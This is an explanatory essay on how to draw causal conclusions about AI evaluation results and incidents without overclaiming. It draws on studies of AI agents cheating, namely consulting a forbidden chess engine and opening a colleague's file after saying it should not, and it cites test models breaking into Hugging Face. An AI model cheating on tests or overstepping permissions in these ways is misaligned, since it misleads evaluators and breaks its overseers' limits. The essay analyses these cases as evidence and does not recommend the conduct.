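# Explaining AI evaluation results and incidents without claiming more than the evidence shows

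## What does it mean to say why an AI system did something?

An explanation of AI behaviour is an account of why an AI system produced a certain result, such as a low test score, a broken rule or a harmful action. Researchers put these explanations in papers, companies in incident reports and journalists in news stories. Nearly all of them contain a causal claim, which is a statement that one thing made another happen or made it more likely. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what such claims mean, but statisticians and computer scientists now have fairly exact answers for the simpler cases. These answers suit AI systems rather well because anyone with access to a model can run it a hundred times, change one thing, and run it a hundred times more, which nobody can do with a patient.

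### Basic terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word broadly, to cover systematic assessments of performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure caused harm, or nearly did. An evaluation can become an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

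Those models were working as agents. An agent is an AI model set up to take many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The setup is everything around the model: the prompt (its written instructions), the tools, the time budget, the safeguards and the scoring. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together. The guide also notes that behaviour varies from run to run, so testers repeat the same task many times.

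A transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did during one run. It often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. What an agent writes can differ from what it achieves. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the tester still has to check the database for a reservation.

In reinforcement learning, developers improve a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend, and it can happen in tests as well as in training. That is why NIST, the US standards agency, wants an evaluation's scoring to reflect what the evaluator meant and to be hard to game.

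### Four kinds of statement

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, provides a useful running example. It repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent plays chess on a machine where it can also reach a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves. Asking the engine for a move during the game counts as cheating. The original prompt described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", and under it OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of twenty runs. The researchers then changed only that sentence, so that it described measuring chess ability "with other players". Astra's rate fell to 15%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 30% to zero.

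Astra consulted the engine in 18 of 20 runs. This is an observation, and establishing it requires a log and a rule for what counts as consulting the engine. The drop in that rate when the sentence changed is an effect, and establishing it requires a comparison in which only one factor differs.

A mechanism claim is about what inside the model, or inside the wider system, produced the effect. Phan and colleagues suggest that because no agent can beat a best-in-class engine by its own play, the original sentence set an impossible task and left the agent unclear about what the testers expected. This is plausible, but swapping the sentences does not isolate that mechanism. The old sentence also mentions algorithms where the new one mentions players, and it asks the agent to "beat" something. Any of these features might have produced the effect. Testing a third prompt that sets an impossible task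 in quite different words would help show which one did.

Finally, a motive claim is a claim that the model acted to reach some goal, for instance that Astra wanted to win by any means. The runs are consistent with that motive, but also with an agent that thought the engine was a permitted tool. Even a written statement of intent may not settle the matter. In a protein design task from the same study, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted work, then opened the file in its next command.

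This invented sentence resembles some that appear in news coverage: "Desperate to win, the AI overrode its safety training and cheated after researchers told it to beat the world's best chess programs." "Cheated" combines an observation with a judgement about the rules. "After researchers told it" implies that the instruction caused the cheating, but the sentence gives no comparison to support this. "Overrode its safety training" describes a mechanism, for which the experiment contains no evidence. "Desperate to win" describes a motive. Because the sentence presents all of these in the same way, a reader cannot tell which parts anybody tested. A version that keeps to the evidence would read: "The AI consulted a chess engine, which the researchers counted as cheating, in 18 of 20 games, and in 3 of 20 after they reworded one sentence of its instructions."

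### Causes, counterfactuals and Pearl's three levels

Here, a cause is something without which the result would not have happened, or would have been less likely. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the cause. Courts apply the same idea in the "but for" test, when they ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, gives medical examples. What a symptom tells us about a disease is a question of association, whether taking an aspirin will stop my headache is a question of intervention, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache is a counterfactual question, about something that has already happened. Answering a question at one level requires information from that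 level or a higher one, so even a large number of associations can't answer a question about intervention without causal assumptions.

*CheatBench* found an association between suspicion and cheating. Agents that voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, and the others in 62.3%. This doesn't establish that suspicion makes agents cheat. An agent that explores more will find more of the planted bait, which gives it more reason for suspicion and more chances to cheat, and that could produce the same percentages even if suspicion had no effect. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by telling a random half of the agents that they were in a test. The chess experiment is already an intervention, because the researchers set the wording themselves and nothing about a run could influence which prompt it received. A counterfactual question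 about the chess test would be whether Astra, in one particular game where it consulted the engine, would have left the engine alone if it had been given the other sentence.

The same levels apply to claims about a model's internal workings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the activations at one layer (the numbers the network computes there), she can claim that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that effect for the conditions tested. She can't yet claim that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). It is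 a counterfactual question which edit would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with, and the answer may not apply to any other prompt. Edits can also do more than the researcher intends, and experiments in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) found considerable side effects from commonly used techniques.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Pearl's ladder on the grounds that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the upper two levels. According to *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), Pearl replies that the two levels still differ strongly in one technical sense. Wherever one draws that line, explaining a rate over many runs is different from explaining what happened in a single run, and most writing about incidents is about a single run.

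### Many runs and one run

Whether a prompt raises the rate of a behaviour is a different question from whether it caused the behaviour in a particular run. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) strictly separate these two kinds of question, calling the first kind "effects of causes" and the second "causes of effects". John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction in 1843. He warned that the effects of causes are much easier to study than the causes of effects, but according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), this warning has largely gone unheeded.

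Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show general causation (Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (it did so in their own cases). The court held that they had not established general causation for the lower doses, but it was open to considering general causation for the highest dose. It also held that specific causation could not be established in the two cases selected for closer attention.

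Rerunning an AI model on the same task without the suspect line produces a new run and does not show how the old one would have gone. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and a component called the sampler draws each token at random from the probabilities that the network computes. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain that a true counterfactual requires both the changed text and a sampler that behaves exactly as it did the first time. Ordinary models let one change the text but not replay the sampler. The researchers built a sampler that stores its random state and can replay it, and they tried it on two small open models. Even then, the result depends on how one assumes the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, because different designs can match the same probabilities and still give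 different counterfactual texts. For an agent on a live network, one would also have to replay its surroundings, such as web pages that have since changed.

The rates still give some information about the single run, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a test has 200 runs, and 100 of them, chosen at random, get a certain line in the prompt. The behaviour occurs in 40 of the 100 runs with the line and in 10 of the 100 without it, so the line raises the rate by 30 percentage points. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses the term "probability of necessity" for the probability that, in one of those 40 runs, the behaviour would not have occurred without the line.

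Imagine that everything else about a run, including its random draws, is already settled before the line goes in or stays out. Some runs would then show the behaviour either way. Call their number *a*, per hundred. Another *b* would show it only with the line, *c* only without it, and the rest never. The test gives two equations:

*a* + *b* = 40 (with the line)

*a* + *c* = 10 (without the line)

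Subtracting gives *b* = 30 + *c*. The probability of necessity is the share of the 40 that needed the line, which is *b*/40, or (30 + *c*)/40. Since *c* is between 0 and 10, the probability is between 0.75 and 1. The lower bound comes from the formula that Tian and Pearl derive for random assignment, (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40 = 0.75.

Getting exactly 0.75 requires assuming that *c* is zero, meaning that the line would not have prevented the behaviour in any run. This assumption, called monotonicity or "no prevention", is not safe to take for granted with language models. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, the average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra but rose from 74.9% to 79.6% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a line can make one model cheat more, it may well do the same in some runs of another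 model, and an average would hide those runs.

The number changes if we assume that no hidden factor determines a run's outcome in advance. Watson and Beckers (2026) consider systems that are random in this way in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. The imagined run without the line is then a new random draw, with a 90% chance of not showing the behaviour.

| Assumption, beyond random assignment | Probability that the line was necessary |
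|---|---|
| None | 0.75 to 1 |
| The line never prevents the behaviour | 0.75 |
| Runs are random all the way down, with no hidden factors | 0.90 |

All three rows are based on the same 200 runs. More runs would make the rates more precise but would not help to choose between the rows. With 100 runs on each side, the usual margin of error puts the 30-point effect between about 19 and 41 points, and the lower bound of 0.75 could be as low as about 0.53. The same arithmetic on Astra's chess games puts the probability that the original sentence was necessary between 0.83 and 0.94, if the rates from twenty runs are treated as exact.

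The single case must also resemble the cases that supplied the rates, a condition Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. A run picked from the 200 meets this condition by design, but if an agent misbehaved in a customer's office, with different tools and a longer prompt, anyone applying the rates to that case has to argue that the condition holds.

The line can also be necessary for the behaviour without being close to sufficient. On the same figures, in a run that went well without the line, the chance that adding it would have produced the behaviour is only between 0.33 and 0.44. "The line made the model do it" suggests a much higher chance.

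### Why "the cause" is partly a choice

A single result can have many necessary causes. In a game where Astra consulted the engine, it probably would not have done so if the prompt had contained the other sentence, and it could not have done so if the testers had closed the connection to the engine. The harness may matter too. Across nine task categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. The probabilities of necessity for such factors do not have to add up to 1. The probability is exactly 1 for the open connection and at least 0.83 for the sentence used in the prompt. So it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the blame is left for the model's training after subtracting the prompt's share.

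The "but for" test can also miss causes. If a prompt contains two lines and either alone would have produced the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Dawid and Musio think philosophy does not yet have a mature account of such competing causes. In practice, a tester can remove both lines together, then try each alone.

A writer who names one cause is therefore selecting, and some selections are better than others. The chosen factor has to pass the counterfactual test, preferably in an experiment, and the writer should state what it is being compared with. For example, asking whether Lipitor caused a woman's diabetes could mean comparing her 80-milligram dose with 40 milligrams or with none. Dawid and Musio stress that each comparison involves a different imagined world, and that the right choice of what to hold fixed in it depends on context.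 The chess researchers replaced a sentence rather than deleting it, so their result compares two wordings and doesn't show how Astra would have played with no such sentence.

The right explanation also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know why Astra cheated more under one prompt than under the other should name the sentence, since the engine was open in both. Someone who wants to stop the cheating might well name the open engine, because closing it works whatever the prompt says. Both explanations are legitimate if the writer states the purpose and mentions the other conditions known to have mattered. Investigators who look for a single "root cause" face the same choice. If OpenAI explained a game in which Astra cheated by the prompt alone, a reader could fairly ask why Claude Fable 5.1, given the same original prompt, left the engine alone in 14 games out of 20.

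## How often do reports claim more than their evidence shows, and why are they believed?

Complaints about overclaiming in AI research go back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his field for abandoning self-discipline. In 2026, two teams tried to count how often overclaiming happens, and each arrived at about half. But they counted different things, and both figures depend on how one reads a few common words.

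### Speculation presented as explanation

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed four bad habits in machine-learning papers. Two concern causes: authors present speculation as explanation, and they credit an improvement to the wrong part of their work.

One example of the first habit is the explanation given for batch normalization, a very successful technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, said it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the earlier layers change during training. But they never specified how to measure that change, so their explanation was too vague to be clearly true or false. Other researchers repeated it anyway, and one team wrote, also in 2015, that it was "well known"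 that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Some later work suggests that the explanation is wrong.

There was good evidence that batch normalization improved training, but much weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of why it did. People seem to have believed the explanation because the improvement itself was well supported.

The second habit produces false explanations of progress. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of published improvements in language modelling, which researchers had credited to new network designs. The gains came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training starts. With equally careful tuning, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. An ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the result, can often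 catch this kind of mistake, but Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors too often propose many changes at once without running one.

They also criticize their own work. Steinhardt had written that the large number of dimensions in a dataset gives an attacker "more room to construct attacks", without running any experiment to measure whether it does. The two say they wanted to share half-formed intuitions and were reluctant to label a central part of an argument as speculation, so researchers can overclaim without acting in bad faith. They contrast this with a 2014 paper on dropout, another training technique, which contains a long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction but keeps all of it in a section headed "Motivation".

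Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, preferring work by established researchers they admired. Their article therefore shows that the habits exist in good work, but not how common they are.

### Claims that outrun the method

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often claims exceed the evidence in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two scores, using Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual).

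The first score is for the method. Training a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activations scores 1, because the researcher only observes the model. Replacing or deleting activations and watching the output scores 2. A few demanding tests score 3, such as showing that no other component could produce the behaviour. The second score is for the wording. "Correlates with" scores 1 and "causally affects" scores 2. "Encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" all score 3, because they suggest that the researcher has found the mechanism the model really uses. A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method. For example, if a researcher trains a classifier to detect sentiment and then writes that the model "encodes" sentiment, the gap is two levels.

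Of the 185 claims that could receive both scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain the gaps.

This number changed when the claims were scored again. The main scores came from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, working with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims using the same written instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims this time, nearly 12 percentage points below its first result.

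The models disagreed more on the wording scores than on the method scores. All seven gave the same method score to 70% of the claims, but the same wording score to only 34%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.66 for the method scores and 0.56 for the wording scores. Only the method scores met the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

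Much depends on how "encodes" is classified. Joshi and colleagues' scoring instructions put it at the third level, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, the first level. Under the checklist, the sentiment claim above has no gap. The team acknowledges that researchers often use "encodes" loosely, to mean that one can read a property off the activations. When they dropped the 12 gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the overall rate fell to 47.0%. Their scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes", but the annotator's notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims.

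Joshi and colleagues found that between a third and two thirds of the claims in 50 interpretability papers, depending on who was reading, risked misleading someone who takes the words at face value. Such a reader, for example a policymaker skimming an abstract, could believe the researchers had a stronger kind of evidence than they did. The papers were not chosen at random, so the rate can't be generalized to the whole field. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing it as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they use to illustrate inflated wording reports a result that several other groups have since replicated.

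### From one model to "AI"

A claim can also cover more systems than anyone tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for this problem in studies that test large language models (LLMs) on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. In their made-up but typical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without a reasoning mode or tools, and conclude in their abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A news story then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. A reader of that story can't tell that the model's size or the lack of reasoning and tools might explain the failure.

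The pair searched a large index of academic papers and found 18,574 that met their criteria. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and judged whether the conclusion was about the model tested or about AI in general. It put around 42% of abstracts in the second group. To find out how far to trust it, Gringras and Salahshoor also labelled a sample themselves, each without seeing the other's labels, and ended up with 231 papers with an agreed label. (Where they disagreed, another AI model applied their rules under Gringras's direction.)

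Against these labels, DeepSeek caught about 75% of the abstracts that generalised to AI as a whole, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. So it was missing more than it was adding, and 42% is too low. If *x* is the true share, then

0.75*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.42

which gives *x* = 0.37/0.70, or about 0.53. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate correction that works paper by paper, and got 52.5%, with a margin of error from 47.3% to 57.9%. In the hand-labelled sample the share was 53.2%. Had they relied on one coder's labels alone, the corrected figure would have been 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder.

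The label is either yes or no, so a study that tests a dozen leading models and generalises carefully gets the same label as a study of one weak model. The labels therefore don't show that half of these abstracts are unjustified. Gringras and Salahshoor also report a much stricter measure for fields where a comparison with human performance is expected. A paper fails it only if it tested a model far behind the best available, left out important details of the setup, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without any human comparison. On that measure, 8.9% of papers failed.

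The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by 10.45 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher on that index than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the full text of a paper usually omits details of how the model was tested. Of the papers whose full text could be analysed, 18.4% gave the date of the test, and of those testing a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. The problem also seems to be growing, as the share of hand-labelled papers that generalised to AI as a whole rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

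Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they can't tell how many of the conclusions would change.

### From paper to press release to news

This kind of counting has a longer history in health research, where researchers have also traced claims into the news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 related news stories. For studies that had only found correlations, they rated how strongly each text claimed a cause. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom of their scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. They counted a press release or news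 story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the journal article.

A third of the press releases exaggerated a causal claim. When they did, 81% of the news stories exaggerated it too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. Most of the exaggeration in these stories was already in the text that the universities had sent out, although journalists often get the blame for hype.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a replication with the same title, found nearly the same pattern in press releases from 2014 and 2015, with 82% against 16%. (An earlier finding about exaggerated health advice did not replicate, probably because it is hard to define when advice is exaggerated.)

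The link between exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news is also a correlation, as Sumner and colleagues point out, so it doesn't establish that one causes the other. Something about a particular journal article might lead the press officer and the journalist to overstate it independently. Testing this would require changing the press releases and seeing whether the news changes.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. The effect on the news was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories based on press releases selected for changes and 52% of the others. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily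 be chance. However, many of the press releases needed no change, and the press offices rejected 24 of the 59 suggestions, so the trial was not very sensitive. When the researchers grouped press releases by their final wording, the main claims in the news matched the evidence in 67% of stories where the press release did too, and 39% where it did not. But that comparison is not random, so something other than the press release could explain the gap. I still think a causal link is likely, because journalists do work from press releases, but the experiment does not establish how large the effect is.

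*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from before and after Sumner's paper came out in December 2014. The share that presented a correlation as a cause when the journal article had not fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. The team does not credit Sumner's paper with the drop, since other things changed over the same period and 2014 may just have been a bad year. They also found causal claims in about 40% of the journal articles that were based on correlations, a problem that comparing press releases with journal articles does not detect.

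It is also unclear whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. A Dutch study, however, found that exaggerated releases got more coverage. Bratton and colleagues believe that most overstatement is unintentional and comes from wanting to be clear and to make an impact. Lipton and Steinhardt said something similar about their own papers.

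Evidence about AI can reach the public in fewer steps. A company's blog post may serve as both the research report and the press release, leaving journalists without a more cautious version to check it against.

### Knowing how it ended

Overclaiming is common, at least in wording. Psychologists have found several reasons why readers accept it, though mostly in experiments unrelated to AI.

Someone who explains an incident already knows how it ended. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had occurred. They showed hindsight bias, rating that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know either.

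Later studies have also found hindsight bias, with some complications. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Those who started with the hindsight instructions dropped from 59% to 49% when they switched to the foresight instructions, so people may be able to correct for the bias when asked. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. But they also rated the outcome as *less* foreseeable and *less* inevitable after learning it, the opposite of the usual finding.

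Hindsight can lead investigators to overstate causes because it makes other outcomes seem less likely than they were. Suppose an agent breaks into a system it should have left alone, and an investigator finds that it had earlier written "there may be a way around this restriction". An investigator who reads only this transcript may see the remark as an obvious warning, and perhaps as the moment when things went wrong, because they don't see the harmless runs that contain the same remark. If it appears in 200 out of 10,000 runs, and two of those 200 end in a break-in, then 99% of the runs containing it were harmless. The remark might still be a useful signal if break-ins are even rarer without it, but it is far from enough to explain why this run ended in one.

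### Technical detail and the feeling of understanding

Explanations of AI behaviour often include technical language, and some evidence suggests that such language makes an explanation more persuasive even when it adds nothing. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological phenomena. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while bad ones only restated it. Each kind was shown with or without irrelevant information about the brain. The first of the three experiments had 81 participants with no special training, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

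*Idea Technology and Ideology* recounts work by Weisberg's group, which found that people without advanced training preferred explanations that mentioned the brain. The boost was especially large for bad explanations. Participants usually chose a good explanation over a bad one, unless only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate two famous studies, one on neuroscientific explanations and one on brain images, had largely failed. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to find that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. The effect of irrelevant neuroscientific text has a better record, as Weisberg's own group has found it more than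 once. Scurich and Shniderman suggest that prior beliefs matter too. Their participants found the same neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with what they already thought, and poor when it didn't.

The phrase "a deception feature became active" may affect readers of an AI explanation the way "the frontal lobe" affects readers of a psychological one. These experiments did not test that, but it seems a reasonable guess to me, because both phrases can restate the behaviour in mechanistic terms without explaining how the mechanism works.

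Writers can likewise overestimate their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things such as zippers and can openers work. The participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them and rated their understanding again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their ratings went down. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The effect has replicated well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants.

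One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who works with an AI model every day may know which prompts get good results but have little idea why. Another possible reason, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

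Writers can also adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to quickly test an explanation by writing out its steps. For "the model cheated because training had rewarded it for cheating", the writer would need to say which behaviour the training rewarded, how often, and what makes that behaviour similar to the one in the incident. If the writer can't fill in these steps, the explanation is a hypothesis.

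### Why a fuller story is less likely to be true

People also prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an uninformative label for the phenomenon, according to studies cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. This is a problem because each extra claim makes an error more likely.

In the classic demonstration, from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. One objection is that some people may take "bank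 teller" to mean "bank teller who is *not* a feminist", since the other option mentions feminism. If so, they are answering a different question and not necessarily making an error in probability.

The rule itself is simple. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and since the last term is at most 1, adding B can never raise the total. It leaves the total unchanged only if B is certain once A is true.

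The chess experiment from *CheatBench* shows how quickly an explanation can become less likely as claims are added to it. For a game in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine under the original prompt, the chance that it would have left the engine alone under the other wording was between 0.83 and 0.94, or roughly 0.9. An explanation might add that the original wording had this effect because it set an impossible task, and that Astra wanted to win whatever the rules were. If we give these two claims invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, the chance that the whole explanation is true falls to about 0.27.

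| The story | Chance that all of it is true |
|---|---|
| Astra consulted the engine because of the wording | 0.90 |
| … which mattered because it set an impossible task | 0.54 |
| … and Astra wanted to win whatever the rules were | 0.27 |

The last version sounds most like an explanation. It has a situation, a pressure and a character with a goal, and each part makes the others seem to fit. It is also probably false, even though each step had at least a 50% chance of being true. A story with five steps at 80% each would be only slightly more likely to be true, at about 33%.

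A report can still be long and name several causes, since an incident may really have had five contributing factors. But an investigator who is 80% sure of each factor should be less than 80% sure that all five contributed. A report is more useful if it gives the confidence for each factor separately.

A detail can also make a story *more* likely if someone has checked it and it supports the story. Suppose the transcript of the chess game contains a note by Astra that using the engine was against the rules, and that such a note is four times as likely if Astra wanted to win whatever the rules were as if it did not. The odds on the motive then rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the note has no bearing on the other steps, the probability of the whole story rises from 0.27 to 0.43. A writer who has no such note but adds that Astra "knew it was cheating" lowers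 the probability below 0.27.

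## What can a test score tell us about why a model succeeded or failed?

In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, a researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could reproduce their expected results exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Most of the original shortfall was therefore due to the scorer, tasks and harness rather than a poor grasp of research.

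### From a score to an ability

A score measures how a model performed in a particular setup. To infer from it that the model can or can't reason, a tester has to make assumptions about what reasoning is and how the questions draw on it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that testers nearly always make such assumptions without stating them.

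The usual assumption comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people:

observed score = true score + random error

If the errors in a test score are random and unrelated to ability, they cancel out over many questions, and the average is a fair estimate. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is reasonable for people but wrong for AI models, whose scores also shift systematically with the phrasing of the question, the rest of the prompt, and settings such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token). These shifts may not cancel out. If one team wrote every question in a style that happens to lower a model's score, adding more of those questions will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

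Other theories give different meanings to the same answers. Item response theory treats ability as a hidden quantity and gives more credit for success on harder questions. Cognitive diagnostic models estimate separate skills, using the tester's list of the skills each question requires. Another approach also lets some skills depend on others.

Jo and Wilson applied all four to seven small open models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But although one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The results differed more on why models failed. Many models did badly at recommending films, and the third analysis could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. The fourth also included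 a skill called "world knowledge", which could explain some of the failures, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

So a claim such as "the model lacks social reasoning" may depend as much on the tester's diagram of skills as on the model's answers. The experiment doesn't show which diagram is right, and Jo and Wilson don't claim to know. A tester could find out by supplying the missing facts and then asking about the same films. If the model then does well, its social reasoning was probably fine.

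### Rival explanations and how to check them

Before attributing a score to an ability, a tester should rule out some duller explanations.

| Rival explanation | Usual effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answers in training | Raises it | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty |
| Prompt format | Either | Rerun with several equivalent wordings and layouts, and report the spread |
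| Token limit | Lowers it | Count the runs that hit the limit, then raise it |
| Missing tools | Lowers it | Supply the tool and rerun |
| Broken or unsolvable items | Usually lowers it | Have an expert or a solver program attempt the items |
| Scorer error | Either | Grade a random sample of passes and failures by hand |

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing just the formatting of a prompt, such as its separators and spacing, could move one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school maths problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly dropped. This suggests that some of the weaker models had partly memorised the benchmark, but memorisation is a poor explanation for the leading models' scores.

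Successes need checking as well as failures, because a scorer can accept wrong answers and an agent may have cheated. A developer whose model scores badly has good reason to look for faults in the test, but if they check only the failures, every correction will raise the score.

When several parts of a setup might explain a score, the standard method is ablation, removing one component at a time. For an agent with a calculator and a memory file, this means running it with both, then with only the memory file, then with only the calculator.

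Removing one component at a time can mislead when components do the same job. Suppose an agent scores 40% with neither of two tools, 60% with either one, and 62% with both. Removing both tools lowers the score by 22 points, but removing either one lowers it by only 2, so a tester who removes one at a time might conclude that the tools hardly matter. Testing all four combinations would reveal the overlap. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, each of which needs repeated runs, so testing them all may be impractical. Testers can at least try removing together the parts that seem likely to substitute for each other.

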